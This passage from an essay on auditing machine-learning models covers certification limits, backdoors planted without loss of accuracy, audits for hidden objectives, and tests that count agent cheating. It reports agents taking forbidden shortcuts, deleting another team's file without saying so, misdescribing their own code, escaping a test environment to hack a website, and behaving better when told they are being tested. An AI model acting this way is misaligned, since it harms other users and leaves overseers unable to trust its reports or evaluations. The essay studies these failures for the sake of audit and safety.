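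The medical evidence is weaker. Ten retina classifiers were fine-tuned from different starting weights but were otherwise identical. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The results of ten skin classifiers also varied across skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for most skin types.

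Some failures in new settings have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the label in the training data, so the most accurate model had to use them, and retrained copies would probably share the fault. Underspecified copies fail in different ways, which a seller can detect by training several and comparing them on unusual inputs. A buyer who receives a single model can't make this comparison.

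### The cost of ruling out every alternative

Perhaps a buyer could choose test examples that only a correct model would pass. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many labelled examples are needed to rule out every function in the hypothesis class except the intended one.

Their sharpest result concerns threshold circuits, networks of gates that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. For any function that a circuit with s gates and at least two layers can compute, an auditor has to check all 2ⁿ n-bit inputs to be certain if the class allows s + 1 gates. For some of these functions, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the class allows only s gates.

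In the proof, the extra gate detects one particular input and overrides the circuit's answer if it was correct, leaving every other answer unchanged. There is one such altered circuit for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, so one example can rule out only one of them. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, one extra attention head and six extra numbers in each position's internal representation have the same effect. More generally, a seller can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, without changing its measured accuracy.

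An auditor who accepts a fixed percentage of errors needs only a polynomial number of examples. But 1 percent of all 100-bit inputs is about 10²⁸ inputs, so the accepted errors could easily include a trigger.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also found rare errors that nobody had planted. They trained 150 transformers to recognize correct sums of two 10-bit numbers. All of them made no mistakes in extensive checks, but ten made errors on a held-out set of about 3.1 million inputs, with a median of five errors each. No two of the ten erred on the same input, so exposing all of them would have taken ten well-chosen examples. An auditor sampling at random would have needed 3,010,601 examples, about 96 percent of the set, for a 95 percent chance of catching all ten.

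One of 150 models made errors with 8-bit numbers, and 44 of 150 did with 12-bit numbers. Still, 140 of the 10-bit models made no held-out errors, so ordinary training produces far fewer faulty models than the worst case allows. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the tendencies of training make certification easier in practice. A buyer facing a dishonest seller can't rely on those tendencies, because the seller may have altered the model after training.

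### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Auditors can also look for evidence of a model's objective in its weights and training data as well as its answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

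Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used probing prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it didn't find the objective.

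Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, but the result matters to a buyer who can verify only accuracy. An accuracy check needs only the model's answers, and a zero-knowledge proof of accuracy hides the weights that the successful teams could study. An audit for hidden objectives also has no equivalent of soundness, because auditors who find nothing may have missed one.

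*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for measuring how often audits succeed. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. In contrast to the four-team experiment, the agent did best with tools that only generate varied prompts, although tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, so a high success rate on these models may not carry over to an objective that arose in ordinary training.

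### Accuracy checks on tempting situations

An auditor can turn some questions about a model's objectives into accuracy checks by changing the task distribution. For example, to test whether an agent cheats when it can, the auditor builds situations where cheating is easy and counts each run in which the agent cheats as an error. The sample sizes for ordinary accuracy checks then apply, as long as the situations are independent.

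This kind of test can reveal differences between models that both rank at the top on general ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

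The scenarios cover more than tampering with a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that checked only the free space would have counted this run as a success.

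Counting runs that cheat as successes can inflate a score considerably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each run audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions against cheating lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still cheated under those instructions, and in four cases a stricter prompt increased cheating.

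The auditor also has to recognize cheating, which people and AI judges can both miss. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find others.

A model's measured cheating rate also depends on which temptations the auditor includes. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different set of temptations and found that Opus 5.5 cheated in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for Fable 5.2.

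The same post, which its author calls very tentative, describes a more serious difficulty. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. In some other runs, Fable 5.2 misdescribed the numbers its code used, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for bugs.

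If a model can distinguish test situations from real ones, its behaviour in the test doesn't limit its behaviour in use. The bound L_Q ≤ R·L_P fails, as in CoinRun, because the inputs in use include features that never occur in the test. The experiment with the added line shows that Fable 5.2 reacts to being told about a test, but it doesn't measure how often the model recognizes one unaided. An auditor can reduce the risk by building tests from real work situations, with the users' permission, and changing them as little as possible.

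### When average performance is enough

For many products, a buyer has no reason to care about the model's objective. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The operator then only needs to care about average behaviour over periods long enough to collect new data and retrain the model. If the task distribution changes, the operator sees the loss rise on fresh samples and corrects the model before the errors add up to serious harm.

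Suppose a shop uses a model to tag ten million product photos a month, and each wrong tag costs it 5 cents. At a loss of 2 percent, wrong tags cost the shop $10,000 a month. Another model with the same loss would cost it the same amount, even if that model recognizes shoes by the background of the photo. The shop can label a new sample every month to check whether the backgrounds have changed. From a proof that its model is near-optimal, the shop would learn almost everything it wants to know, namely whether a better-trained model of the same kind could save a noticeable part of the $10,000.

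Suppose an agent carries out ten million tasks a month and, in one task per million, deletes a database worth $1 million. These errors add 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate but cost $10 million a month on average. The auditor could measure average cost instead of the error rate, but the number of examples required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the largest possible cost. Measuring the average to within $1 per task would take about 1.8 trillion examples.

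Real agents have already caused damage of this kind. InternetUA reported that, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This would count as one failed run when calculating an error rate, regardless of the damage.

Minor errors may also be a warning of serious ones. Cawley (2026) reports this view in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions some supporting evidence from an August 2026 Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. On that evidence, a buyer who gives an agent more responsibility shouldn't assume that its objective is harmless because its mistakes have been minor so far.

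An operator can instead reduce the risk by restricting what the agent can do. If its permissions cap the damage from any single task at $100, measuring the average damage per task to within $1 takes 18,444 examples, the same number as measuring accuracy to within one percentage point. The cap has to hold whatever the agent tries, so the operator must enforce it outside the model.
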